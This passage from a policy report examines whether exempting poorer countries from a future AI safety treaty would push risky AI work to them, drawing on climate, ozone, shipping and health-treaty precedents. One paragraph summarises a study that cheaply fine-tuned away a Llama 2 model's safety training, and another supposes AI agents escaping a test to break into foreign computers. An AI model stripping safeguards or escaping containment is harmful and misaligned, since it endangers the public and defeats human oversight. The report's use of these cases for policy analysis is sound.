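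Others think the Court paid too little attention to history. The Global Observatory's *Whose Responsibility?* (2026) asks how the opinion deals with inequalities created by colonial extraction and dispossession. If a country has weak institutions partly because others plundered it, a standard based on present capability gives it some relief but imposes no extra duty on those who did the damage. This is a reasonable criticism of how the law distributes burdens, but it doesn't show that such a country should take less care than it can manage.

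### What the Court left open

Rajamani, who was external counsel for Vanuatu in the case, finds that the Court settled some old disputes about CBDR and avoided others. The Court didn't decide whether the principle is binding law in its own right or only an aid to interpretation. Judge Xue of China would have called it a general principle that courts can apply directly, but in Rajamani's view she gave no compelling legal reason for this.

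The Court was also unclear about past contributions. It accepted them as a ground for asking more of some states on climate change, but when it explained due diligence under customary law, it mainly discussed capabilities. Rajamani points out that this leaves open whether past contributions, if they do count, count only for harm to something all countries share, such as the atmosphere, or also when one state harms a neighbour. It is also unclear whether they count for damage unrelated to the climate.

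These gaps matter for AI because the best moral argument for charging the United States and China is that they contribute to the risk. Customary law may not yet support that argument. It more firmly supports expecting more of the United States on the grounds that that country has the engineers and the money.

The middle of the Court's spectrum is also vague. Judge Xue counted about 110 developing countries between 40 developed states and 44 least developed countries, and objected that this new category had no credible criteria. Rajamani agrees that criteria are lacking but notes that the climate treaties never had any for their existing categories either. China, India and the Emirates, whose position matters most for frontier models, would all fall in this middle range.

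### How far environmental law reaches

Both advisory opinions concern the environment, so a lawyer who cites them in a dispute about AI has to argue by analogy, which is easier for some rules than for others.

| Rule | Does it extend to AI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Take reasonable care to prevent serious harm to other states | Probably | The Corfu Channel case rested on a general principle, not an environmental one |
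| Show more care as capability grows | Yes, wherever a duty of due diligence exists | The ICJ used a similar test in 2007 for the duty to prevent genocide |
| Use CBDR to interpret the duty | Not without a new agreement | The Court discussed it as a principle of environmental law |
| Assess the risk before starting | By analogy | The customary rule grew out of industrial projects that threatened the environment |
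| Warn states in danger | Probably, if the government knows of the danger | Albania's failure to warn British ships made it responsible |

A poorer country can plead limited capability more confidently than it can invoke common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR), because it does not have to prove that a principle from climate law applies to software. For most purposes, it is enough for a government short of engineers to explain what it was unable to do.

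The 2001 articles also cover only harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences", which excludes, for example, the foreign effects of a change in interest rates. A model that helped someone release a virus would cause physical harm, as would an attack that switched off a hospital's ventilators. An agent that copied health statistics would probably fall outside the articles, though the affected government might have other legal complaints.

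Who does the damage also matters. When a company's own AI agents escape from a test and break into foreign computers, the case resembles a chemical leak from a factory, because the company ran a dangerous activity and the danger crossed the border directly. If criminals in a third country download an open-weight model and use it to attack a hospital, the link to the original state is weaker. Its government could argue that the criminals caused the harm. Others could reply that the government could foresee this kind of misuse and had one good chance to prevent it, before the model's release. Lawyers have not settled the question, so a treaty could usefully do so.

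States disagree about whether due diligence, the duty not to let people use their territory for serious cyber operations against other countries, is binding. France, Germany and Japan have said that it is, while Britain and Israel have been more doubtful. In 2024 the African Union, whose members include most of the least developed countries, said that the duty applies. African governments have thus accepted it in principle, which makes it harder to claim that poor countries see such duties as a burden rich ones want to impose.

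An exemption in a future AI treaty might not remove a state's customary duty to prevent harm. In the climate case, the Court held that this duty applies alongside the climate treaties, rejecting several large emitters' argument that the treaties set out all their relevant obligations. If an AI treaty exempted a lower-middle-income country from testing, states outside the treaty could still complain that the country had failed to take reasonable care. The parties could agree not to bring such complaints against one another, but they would have to say so clearly, and their agreement would not bind anyone else.

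## How risky AI work could move to exempt countries

An exemption for a country with no frontier developers would add little danger unless developers moved their work there to escape the rules. Economists call this shift of regulated activity to exempt places *leakage*. Its effect depends on how much work moves and on how different countries' safety efforts combine.

### How national efforts combine

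Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, set out three ways in which separate efforts can produce a shared result. If x₁ to xₙ are the contributions and X is what everyone gets, then X may be:

- the sum of the contributions (the additive case)
- the smallest of them (the *weakest-link* case)
- the largest of them (the *best-shot* case)

Suppose four landowners on a low-lying island each build the sea wall along their own stretch of coast. If three build walls three metres high and the fourth builds one only one metre high, the whole island is protected only against floods of up to one metre.

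The three cases also give people different reasons to contribute. Hirshleifer found that people neglect a shared good less in weakest-link cases than in additive ones, because an islander who skimps on her wall floods herself along with everyone else. They neglect it more in best-shot cases, because each can wait for someone else to act.

The economist Scott Barrett applied the same scheme to countries in a commentary for Resources, the magazine of an American research institute. He classed cutting greenhouse gases as additive and eradicating smallpox as a weakest-link problem, because any one infected country could have undone it. Deflecting an asteroid would take a single best effort. Barrett is more hopeful than Hirshleifer about the asteroid case, because one country would gain enough from its own survival to pay for the whole mission.

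AI has problems of all three kinds. Spam and petty fraud are additive. Inventing a better test for biological weapons risks is a best-shot problem because one good institute can publish a method for everyone, so excusing Malawi from such research would do almost no harm. Keeping a dangerous model's parameters secret is a weakest-link problem. If ten laboratories hold copies, thieves can target the one with the weakest security, however well the other nine protect theirs.

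A country that is a weak link may be willing but unable to do its part, and other countries may not help even when everyone would gain. In *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (2007), Barrett notes that the campaign to eradicate smallpox struggled to raise money, even though the benefit to the world was more than 400 times the cost.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose ten countries each have an independent 0.1 percent chance per year of releasing a model that causes a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1.0 percent a year. If one of the ten is exempt and its chance is 2 percent instead, the combined chance becomes 1 − (0.999⁹ × 0.98), or about 2.9 percent a year.

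The example now assumes that some of the work moves, that each country's risk depends on how much frontier work it hosts, and that any work in the exempt country carries the higher risk. The table compares this risk with an additive harm, AI-assisted fraud, which costs $10 million a year in each country that follows the rules and twice as much for the same amount of activity in the exempt country. All figures are invented.

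| Case | Yearly chance of a catastrophic release | Yearly losses from fraud |
|---|---|---|
| All ten countries comply | 1.0% | $100 million |
| One is exempt, and no work moves | 2.9% | $110 million |
| One is exempt, and a tenth of the others' work moves there | 4.5% | $119 million |
| One is exempt, and half of the others' work moves there | 10.9% | $155 million |
| All ten are exempt | 18.3% | $200 million |

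Even with the tenth country exempt, the nine careful countries keep the risk of catastrophe at 2.9 percent instead of 18.3 percent. The catastrophe column is therefore not strictly a weakest-link problem, in which their care would achieve nothing. Small independent chances of catastrophe add up much as fraud does. The two columns differ mainly because the exempt country is assumed to be 20 times as dangerous in the catastrophe column and only twice as dangerous in the fraud column. Nobody has measured either ratio. A high ratio is plausible for catastrophic releases if tests catch most of the dangerous models, and a low one is plausible for fraud because criminals already ignore the rules.

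The nine countries also have more room to offset extra fraud than extra risk of a catastrophic release. They could offset the exempt country's additional $10 million in fraud by cutting their own losses by about $1.1 million each. But even if they eliminated their own risk of a catastrophic release, the exempt country's 2 percent risk would be twice the original total.

These figures are based on the assumption that the exempt country already has AI developers. Malawi has none, but developers elsewhere who want to avoid tests will look for the country with the weakest rules, which could be an exempt one like Malawi. The more easily work can move, the closer this comes to a true weakest-link problem.

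### Data centres and rented chips

In 2023, Abungu and colleagues gave an early account of how developers could come to train dangerous AI in poorer countries' data centres. Training a model doesn't require constant exchanges with users, so it can take place far from them. Poorer countries often have cheap land, and their governments may offer generous tax breaks to attract investors. India could also use data protection law to require companies that want Indian data to train their models there. Abungu and colleagues conceded that companies had so far preferred to train close to home. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-4 in Iowa.

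Three years later, most of the computing power is still in rich countries and China. The United States has 43 percent of the world's data-centre capacity and five countries have 69 percent, according to Computer Weekly's *IDCA datacentres report*, which covers data centres of every kind. More than 70 countries devote less than 0.1 percent of their electricity to data centres. Brazil has 197 data centres and India has 153, against 5,427 in the United States, according to Stanford figures in La Nación's *Estos son los países que más albergan centros de datos*, although one giant site can have more computing power than many small ones. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites Oxford researchers who found that only 32 countries host the computing power that advanced AI needs.

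Some of the growth in AI data centers is in middle-income countries. TechRadar's *America now dominates the world's biggest AI data centers* reports rapid expansion in Johor, Malaysia, and Jakarta, Indonesia. Neither Malaysia nor Indonesia is a least developed country, so an exemption for that group alone would not cover these sites.

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) provides the best evidence on why companies build data centres where they do. It modelled the value of the same 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries, of which only India was a lower-income country. How quickly a site could get electricity mattered most. A year's delay would cost an American site $543 million, more than a doubling of electricity prices would. Cheap land and labour made little difference, because chips and other computing equipment account for about 80 percent of the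 upfront cost and sell for similar prices everywhere. India ranked behind the United States despite lower building costs, because projects there take longer.

The model leaves out safety rules, but its estimate of delay costs can be compared with the cost of complying with them. At $543 million a year, a delay costs about $1.5 million a day, so a $500,000 evaluation would cost as much as eight hours of waiting for power. No company would move a data centre to a slower grid to save that. A rule that kept a finished AI model off the market for six months would be a much stronger reason to leave, and so would an outright ban.

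Companies can also rent a foreign data centre instead of building one. In June 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that four Chinese engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, which held data to train a model on rented Nvidia chips. American export controls stopped their company from buying such chips in China. The case shows that training can move quickly to a middle-income country when a rule blocks it at home. But the engineers were avoiding a ban on equipment, which is a much greater obstacle than a safety test.

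Abungu and colleagues suggest that host countries require data centres to identify their customers and report large training runs, and that officials make random inspections. The first two measures would be fairly cheap for the host government, since the operator does most of the work and already knows who pays for the chips. A treaty could require these two even of a country that it exempted from every other duty.

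### Downloaded models

Moving an open-weight model takes only a download, and these models are now close to the frontier. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models sold to the public. In October Epoch AI put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. If a closed model gained a dangerous hacking ability in January, anyone might be able to download an open-weight model with a similar ability by August.

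People can then alter what they download. Abungu and colleagues pointed to low-rank adaptation, a method that needs very little hardware because it trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. In 2023, Simon Lermen and two co-authors used it to strip the safety training from the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 chat model, with one chip and less than $200. The altered model refused only about 1 percent of harmful requests on two standard tests.

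Adding new abilities was harder at the time. One of Abungu and colleagues' examples was Vicuna, a small model trained on 70,000 conversations with ChatGPT. Another AI model judged its answers to be 92 percent as good as ChatGPT's, but the paper cites stricter tests in which such imitators had mostly copied the original model's style rather than its knowledge. This limitation matters less when the downloaded model is only a few months behind the frontier.

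Exempting Malawi would hardly affect the risk that someone removes a model's safeguards, because they could do it in Berlin or Lilongwe and would be hard to catch in either. It matters much more which government can require a test before a model is first released. That test should include an attempt to remove the safeguards, since others are bound to try. China calls itself a developing country, so an exemption for every self-declared developing country would leave the strongest open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, outside the rule.

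Abungu and colleagues propose that developers who alter the most advanced open-weight models should assess the risks and report problems to a government agency, but that their assessments could be less demanding at first than those of large companies. This lighter standard is reasonable for a firm in Nairobi that adapts a model to give farming advice in Swahili. It would be a mistake to extend it to a firm, even a small one, that makes a model better at finding software flaws.

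Strict rules can cause leakage too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that if Western governments restrict open-weight models without offering an alternative, users in countries that can't train their own will turn to informal channels or to suppliers outside Western regulation. The paper calls these effects likely, but the passages that make this argument don't measure them. The effects seem plausible where a rule withholds a model altogether, but less so where users get the same model a few weeks later with a test certificate.

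### What holds companies in place

An exempt country that wants to host risky AI work needs advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them, mostly to American designs, so the United States can control much of the supply. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, China's main alternative, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to about 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

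Export controls on chips would limit the movement of risky AI work to exempt countries only if governments made safety a condition of sale. The United States designed its controls mainly to hold back China, and it could send chips to a country it considered friendly even if that country had no safety rules. Abungu and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone would bar India from buying the best chips.

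A shortage of local AI engineers need not stop a country from hosting frontier training. Malawi has few engineers who could train a frontier model, but a foreign company's staff can run the training from San Francisco, and the host country mainly needs electricians and technicians. Physical security can be a bigger barrier. Phillips-Robins and colleagues rank the United Arab Emirates first of their ten countries in normal conditions, but sixth in a scenario where war with Iran drags on, because of delays, shipping costs and insurance.

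The strongest restraint on American companies may be their own government. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Congress could forbid them to host an unreported training run in Johor as easily as in Texas. Abungu and colleagues accept that American regulation is probably the main way to control American companies. But no federal law requires safety testing, so American developers currently have little to gain by leaving.

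Industry groups still warn that regulation will drive companies away. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which criticises this argument, cites OpenAI's warning that developers will move to places with minimal oversight. It also cites other industry testimony about founders leaving for the United States and Dubai. Companies have an interest in making such threats sound serious. The destinations they name are also rich, so the threats are little evidence of how companies would respond to exemptions for poor countries.

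Moving the legal responsibility for a model would be much easier than moving the chips used to train it. A company could train a model in Texas, transfer it to a subsidiary in an exempt country and have the subsidiary publish it. That might cost a few thousand dollars in legal fees. The judges in the 2011 seabed case worried about a similar use of subsidiaries. A treaty could close this gap by applying the duty wherever a company trains the model, publishes it or has its headquarters. The EU's AI Act already applies to models placed on the European market, wherever they come from, and *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) notes that some lawyers read its rules on location as an attempt to stop companies from avoiding the law by moving.

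### The claim that development needs it

Governments may also weaken the common rules, so that companies would not need to move. Abungu and colleagues argue that stories about what development requires have changed treaties before. At the 2015 Paris climate talks, India argued that poor countries needed room to burn coal and that rich ones should make the deepest cuts. The final agreement says developed countries should lead by adopting economy-wide targets for cutting emissions, but only encourages developing countries to move towards such targets over time.

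Their other example is the WTO's agreement on intellectual property. As AIDS spread, South Africa and other developing countries argued that public health mattered more than drug patents. In 2001 WTO members confirmed that governments could license companies to make patented medicines without the patent owner's consent. Two years later they allowed countries without drug factories to import medicines made under these licenses.

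Abungu and colleagues fear that governments that believe highly capable AI is essential for development might support weaker international rules, stop enforcing privacy law against companies that want training data, or tolerate poor conditions for the workers who label that data. They therefore want developing countries included in the negotiations from the start, because countries that have to fight for a place will distrust the result.

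The WTO's exemption for generic medicines is a less worrying precedent than it may seem, because a generic AIDS drug used in Zambia doesn't endanger people in France. Importing countries also had to take steps to stop traders from reselling the cheap drugs in richer markets, and had to notify the WTO of the quantities they needed. Governments could attach similar conditions when they relax AI safety duties for a model that runs on a company's own servers, but not for a published open-weight model, because anyone can copy it.

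### Ships and their flags

Shipping has had this problem for a century and is the closest test of what might happen with AI. Every merchant ship sails under the flag of a state, which is responsible for making it meet safety rules. Many states register foreign-owned ships, so an owner who dislikes one country's rules can switch flags with some paperwork. Critics call the flags of these states *flags of convenience*. Panama began attracting foreign ships in the 1920s and Liberia in 1948. Together with the Marshall Islands, they now register more than 40 percent of the world's shipping capacity. Liberia is one of the least developed countries, and an American company runs its registry from Virginia.

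In March 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, an American-owned tanker under the Liberian flag, ran aground off Brittany and spilled about 220,000 tonnes of oil. France had no say in how Liberia supervised the ship. Public anger helped persuade 14 European maritime authorities to sign the Paris Memorandum of Understanding in 1982, agreeing to inspect foreign ships in their own ports and detain dangerous ones. The group now has 27 members and carries out about 17,000 inspections a year, and roughly 4 percent of them end in detention. It inspects ships more often if their flag has a bad record, which gives owners a commercial reason to choose a flag with a better record.

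Inspectors also apply the rules to ships from countries that never accepted them. MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, requires its members to give "no more favourable treatment" to the ships of non-members, so a country's ships gain no advantage in members' ports if it stays out of the treaty.

Shipping has become much safer even though most of the world's fleet now flies a foreign flag. Tankers caused about 25 large oil spills a year in the 1970s and fewer than two a year in the 2010s, according to ITOPF, the industry's spill-response body. Port inspections don't explain the whole decline, because governments also required double hulls and navigation improved. But the record shows that registering ships in countries with weak oversight need not lead to worse results if other states inspect the ships themselves.

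Treaty members could treat AI in the same way. They could bar any model from their markets and cloud services until it had passed the common test, whether or not its home country was exempt. An exemption would then be worth little to a company that wanted foreign customers. (Some proposals would go further and certify whole countries.)

Port inspections fail when a ship never enters a port with strict inspections. In 2002 the *Prestige*, an ageing tanker under the Bahamian flag, was sailing past north-western Spain when it broke up, and its oil covered hundreds of kilometres of coast. Since 2022 hundreds of old tankers, some under false flags, have carried Russian oil in defiance of Western sanctions and have largely avoided ports where inspectors would detain them. Similarly, an AI model that criminals download from a file-sharing network never passes through a market where regulators could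 stop it.

A single failure can also destroy more in AI than in shipping. The *Amoco Cadiz* oil spill ruined fisheries and beaches, but governments were able to learn from it and build an inspection system afterwards. An AI treaty would need inspections in place before a comparable accident with a biological weapon, because afterwards would be too late.

### Measured leakage

Climate policy has the best measurements of leakage, which economists express as a rate. If Europe cuts emissions by 100 tonnes and emissions elsewhere rise by 14 tonnes as a result, the leakage rate is 14 percent. That was the average Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion found in a 2014 review of 25 studies, most of which relied on economic models. The typical range was 5 to 25 percent. The average fell to 6 percent when countries charged imports for the carbon emitted in making them.

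Studies of what companies actually did are less consistent. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2022) followed 1,122 multinational companies from 2007 to 2014 and found no evidence that Europe's carbon market made them shift emissions abroad. However, the carbon price was low for much of that time, and many factories received free permits. Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr (2015) estimated that when countries accepted limits under the Kyoto Protocol, the carbon content of their imports from countries without limits rose by about 8 percent as a result.

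If 14 percent of the work moved in the ten-country example, the yearly chance of a catastrophe would rise from 2.9 to about 5.2 percent. The carbon rate is only a rough guide for AI and could be too high or too low. Much of the modelled carbon leakage happens through fuel prices, because oil becomes cheaper for everyone else when rich countries burn less of it. Chips could also become cheaper elsewhere if strict countries bought fewer of them. A trained model is also much easier to move than a cement works.

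Leakage can also hurt the country that receives the work. In 2009 the United States cut the lead it allowed in the air by 90%, and companies sent many more used car batteries to Mexico for recycling. Shinsuke Tanaka, Kensuke Teshima and Eric Verhoogen (2022) found that more babies with low birth weight were then born close to Mexican recycling plants than slightly further away. Similarly, a company might test an unproven medical chatbot in an exempt country's clinics because regulators at home would not allow it. Patients there would bear the risk, and the company could then sell the finished product to richer customers at home.

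## How delays and exemptions worked in earlier treaties

Five earlier agreements show how exemptions and delays have worked. Three deal with harms that cross borders, namely ozone damage, global warming and epidemics. The other two are trade agreements, one on patents and one on customs, where a country that does less mainly costs foreign companies money or slows its own trade.

### Montreal: ten extra years under a ceiling

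Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. They drift up to the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. They do the same damage to the ozone layer whichever country they come from. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required members to halve their use of CFCs by 1999. They later tightened it to require rich countries to stop almost entirely by 1996.

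The original *Article 5*, published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, let a developing country delay each step by ten years if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the listed chemicals per person a year. Americans then used more than a kilogram each. The extra time was only for "basic domestic needs", and a country's use could not rise above 0.3 kilograms per person during the delay. The amended version, also published by the Secretariat, gave countries until 1 January 1999 to qualify.

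The ceiling was so generous that China and India, which together had about two billion people in 1990, could legally have used 600,000 tonnes a year, more than half of what the whole world used in 1986. Their refusal to join was therefore a serious threat to the treaty, and it gave them a strong position in the negotiations over money. In 1987 rich countries had promised only to "facilitate" aid and access to technology. In London in 1990 they agreed to set up a Multilateral Fund to pay the extra cost of switching to safer chemicals. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992.

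In London, members also accepted that poorer countries' ability to comply would depend on this help. A country that didn't get enough help could notify the treaty's secretariat, and the other members could not start proceedings against it while they considered the problem. The arrangement gave poorer countries both more time to comply and help in doing so.

The fund covers new equipment, patents, training and the early retirement of old machines, according to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026). Only countries outside the developing group must contribute, and their shares are based on an adjusted version of the UN budget scale with the same 22 percent cap. The fund started with $240 million for its first three years. The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* reports that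 it had approved about $4.5 billion by the end of 2025. It has worked in 144 countries and helped eliminate 510,000 tonnes of production and use, weighted by the harm each chemical does to ozone. That comes to about $8,800 a tonne, including some money spent on newer chemicals that don't harm ozone.

Countries that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol risked losing trade. Members had to ban imports of CFCs from non-members from 1990, and later stopped exporting to them too. South Korea, a growing exporter of refrigerators and cars, was among the countries that joined partly because of these restrictions. Under an exception published in the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989), East Germany's law gazette, members could keep importing from a non-member that they had found to be in full compliance. A country could therefore avoid the penalty by following the rules without joining.

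Developing countries had to freeze their use of CFCs in 1999, halve it by 2005, cut it by 85 percent by 2007 and end it by 2010. They ended up with 14 more years than rich countries, because rich countries had moved their own deadline forward. The Multilateral Fund reports that developing countries have completed the phase-out. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports that countries have eliminated 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances worldwide. The 2026 Antarctic ozone hole was the largest in a decade because of an unusually strong polar vortex, but ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that researchers still expect recovery by the 2070s.

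The delay did cause problems. Developing countries' use of CFCs rose until the mid-1990s, and smugglers took cheap CFCs from countries that could still make them to countries that no longer could. At one point, American officials ranked CFCs second only to cocaine by value among goods smuggled through Miami.

### The factories nobody had reported

The largest known breach of the CFC ban came after the delay had ended. From 2013, world emissions of CFC-11, a chemical used to make insulating foam, rose when they should have been falling, although governments had declared no CFC-11 production. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, published in *Nature* in 2019, used air measurements from an island in South Korea and another in Japan to trace part of the increase to eastern China, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces.

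In *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11*, Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues (2021) attributed about 60 percent of the global increase in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China, give or take 40 percentage points. They estimated that the world released between 120,000 and 440,000 tonnes more than expected by 2019. This would delay the recovery of the ozone layer by 0.4 to 1.3 years globally and up to about three years over Antarctica.

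China's deadline had passed in 2010, so its government couldn't claim that the deferral allowed the new production. The fund had agreed in 1999 to pay China $150 million to close its CFC factories, but this didn't prevent the new production because inspectors could check only the factories they knew about.

Scientists first reported the rise in 2018. China's government then cracked down on illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had fallen back to their 2008–2012 level. The quick fall is good evidence that exposure mattered, since the deadline and the fund hadn't changed. *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that emissions of a related chemical also kept falling.

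The discovery depended partly on luck, because the two islands lie downwind of eastern China. Chipperfield and colleagues note that few regions of the world have measurements of this kind, and nobody has found where the rest of the increase came from. In 2026 the Multilateral Fund set aside $9.25 million for three pilot projects to improve regional monitoring.

### Kigali: two groups of developing countries

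Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete the ozone layer but warm the climate. In 2016, members agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to cut HFCs too. This time they divided developing countries into two groups.

| Group | First limit | Final cut |
|---|---|---|
| Most rich countries | 10% cut in 2019 | 85% by 2036 |
| Group 1: most developing countries, including China and Malawi | Freeze in 2024 | 80% by 2045 |
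| Group 2: India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and six Gulf states | Freeze in 2028 | 85% by 2047 |

The United Arab Emirates therefore has four more years than Malawi to freeze its use, though it is many times richer per person. The Gulf states argued that alternatives were unproven in very hot weather. The heat was a technical reason for more time, but the Gulf states could also afford to install better equipment sooner than Malawi could.

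By November 2026, 176 of the protocol's 198 parties had ratified the Kigali amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. The holdouts include Qatar, which is very rich, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which is very poor. At their meeting that month, the parties agreed to provide the fund with $695 million for 2027–2029. Of this, $360 million is new money, about a third less than donors agreed for the previous three years. The total is also well below the $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion that the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel had estimated developing countries would need, as allAfrica reported at the start of the talks. Monitoring is again a problem. KT Press notes that emissions of HFC-23, a by-product of making refrigerants, do not match what governments report.

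### Kyoto: an exemption with no end date

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrialised countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to an average of about 5 percent below 1990 levels over 2008 to 2012. It set no targets for developing countries, no date on which targets would begin and no ceiling on their emissions in the meantime.

The Kyoto Protocol's exemption covered every country outside a list that negotiators had drawn up in 1992, mainly of rich countries and former communist states in Europe. There was no test of whether a country counted as developing, so Singapore, Qatar and Saudi Arabia were exempt. South Korea was also exempt, although it had joined the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, a year before the protocol was agreed.

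In July 1997, five months before the final negotiations, the US Senate voted 95–0 against joining any climate agreement that set new limits for rich countries without also setting scheduled commitments for developing countries in the same period. The resolution also opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy. President Clinton's government signed the Kyoto Protocol but never asked the Senate to approve it, and President Bush rejected it in 2001. The treaty therefore lost the largest emitter among the industrialised countries, which had produced 36 percent of their carbon dioxide emissions in 1990.

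Exempt countries could get help through a market in which, for example, a company in Germany could pay for a project that cut emissions in India and count the reduction towards its own obligations. Some of these payments were badly designed. Refrigerant factories in China and India earned credits for destroying HFC-23, the same by-product that now worries the Montreal Protocol's members. In 2007 the American lawyer Michael Wara estimated in *Nature* that such credits would be worth about €4.7 billion by 2012, for work that would cost less than €100 million. The credits gave some factories a reason to make more refrigerant so they could destroy more HFC-23. The European Union stopped accepting these credits in 2013.

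In a 2016 study, Igor Shishlov and colleagues found that all 36 countries that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol and had targets met them, though nine needed to buy credits or use other flexible rules. Much of the reduction came from the collapse of industry in eastern Europe in the 1990s, before anyone had signed the protocol. Meanwhile, China's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry rose from about 3.5 billion tonnes in 1997 to nearly 10 billion in 2012, and India's more than doubled. World emissions in 2012 were more than 50 percent above their 1990 level.

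The exemption didn't cause all of this growth. China was industrialising rapidly and would probably have refused a binding limit, so the realistic alternative may have been a treaty without China. Its emissions per person were also about a seventh of America's in 1997. The stronger criticism is that nothing in the protocol changed as China grew. By 2006 China was the world's largest emitter, but it still had no target and no agreed point at which it would get one.

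### Paris: every country sets its own duty

The Paris Agreement of 2015 ended the exemption but also dropped negotiated targets. Every country must submit a climate plan every five years and report on its progress, but it chooses its own target and doesn't breach the agreement by missing it. This resembles letting every country, rich or poor, write its own lighter standard.

Countries have often failed even to submit plans on time. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *2025年ベレン気候変動会議のサマリー* (2026), a report on the November 2025 climate conference in Belém, Brazil, found that most plans in the third round were very late and that together the plans fell far short of the agreement's goals. Several countries had still submitted nothing. Countries also disagree about money. According to a UN estimate in Asianet Newsable's *Canada, UK Outline Climate Funding Plans as COP31 Talks Expose Divide* (2026),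 developing countries will need $305 billion a year by 2035 to adapt to a warmer climate, but rich countries provided only around $30 billion in public finance for this in 2024.

China has commitments of its own under the Paris Agreement, as the senators had said they wanted, but the United States still left in 2020 and again in 2026. Exempting China from Kyoto gave American opponents a popular argument, but ending the exemption did not secure lasting American participation. An AI treaty that binds India and the Emirates could similarly fail in Washington for other reasons.

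### The health deadline that kept moving

The International Health Regulations (2005) bind 196 states. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) wrote them after SARS, a new respiratory disease, spread from China to more than two dozen countries in 2003. A state must tell the WHO about a possible international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. It must also be able to detect such an emergency, which requires laboratories, trained staff and a system for tracking disease.

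The duty to report applied as soon as the International Health Regulations took effect in June 2007. States had five years to build the capacities needed for the other duties. Any state, rich or poor, could then ask for two more years if it justified the need and submitted a plan, and for a further two in exceptional circumstances.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 2012 | Original deadline: 42 of 192 WHO members, or 22%, had the required capacities |
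| June 2014 | End of the first extension; 64 states said that year that they met the minimum |
| 2015 | WHO members extended the deadline to 2016 for the 81 states that had asked |
| June 2016 | End of the second extension; almost half of states still did not fully comply |

Progress was real but slow, and most of the figures come from governments' self-assessments. In *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2013), WHO already expected many states to seek a second extension the following year. Legge (2025) recounts that a committee reviewing these requests in November 2014 criticised countries that were making no progress, as earlier reviewers had. But the committee had no penalty to threaten them with. The figure for 2016 comes from a committee member who wrote for the World Economic Forum (2016) that the failure was "exposing the world to unnecessary risk".

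The regulations asked states to help one another "to the extent possible" but created no fund. Aid came late and outside the regulations. Legge notes that the United States was funding work in 30 countries under the Global Health Security Agenda, a partnership launched in 2014, two years after the original deadline.

By then Ebola, one of the dangers the regulations were meant to contain, had broken out in West Africa. A small child in a village in southern Guinea died of it in December 2013, but nobody identified the virus until March 2014, when it was already spreading towards Liberia and Sierra Leone. More than 28,000 people caught it and more than 11,000 died, nearly all in those three countries. Travellers and evacuated patients took it to seven others, including Nigeria, the United States and Spain. At the November 2014 committee meeting, the WHO's head cited Ebola as proof of the need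 for strong regulations.

None of the three countries worst affected by the Ebola epidemic had the capacities required by the International Health Regulations. But the extensions probably did little to cause the epidemic. Liberia had about 50 doctors for more than four million people and had emerged from a civil war in 2003. Refusing it an extension would have put it in breach without helping it build laboratories. The WHO also waited until August 2014 to declare an international emergency, months after Guinea had confirmed the outbreak.

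Nigeria's experience supports the case for early help. When a traveller from Liberia with Ebola collapsed at Lagos airport in July 2014, officials used staff and an emergency centre from the country's polio campaign, which foreign donors had helped fund. They traced nearly 900 contacts and ended the outbreak at 20 cases and eight deaths. Nigeria was also a poorer country that had been working towards the same deadline, but it had trained staff available when the outbreak began.

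Guinea's delay also shows that reporting duties are hard to separate from capacity duties. Reporting a disease outbreak or an AI incident is cheap, but it depends on the expensive capacity to identify what happened. Guinea's government had to notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing the outbreak, but its health service took three months to identify the disease.

### Patents: a deferral extended three times

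The WTO's agreement on intellectual property took effect in 1995 and requires members to protect patents for 20 years. Rich countries had one year to comply, and least developed countries (LDCs) had until the start of 2006. Other developing countries had five years, with extra time for patents on some products, such as medicines.

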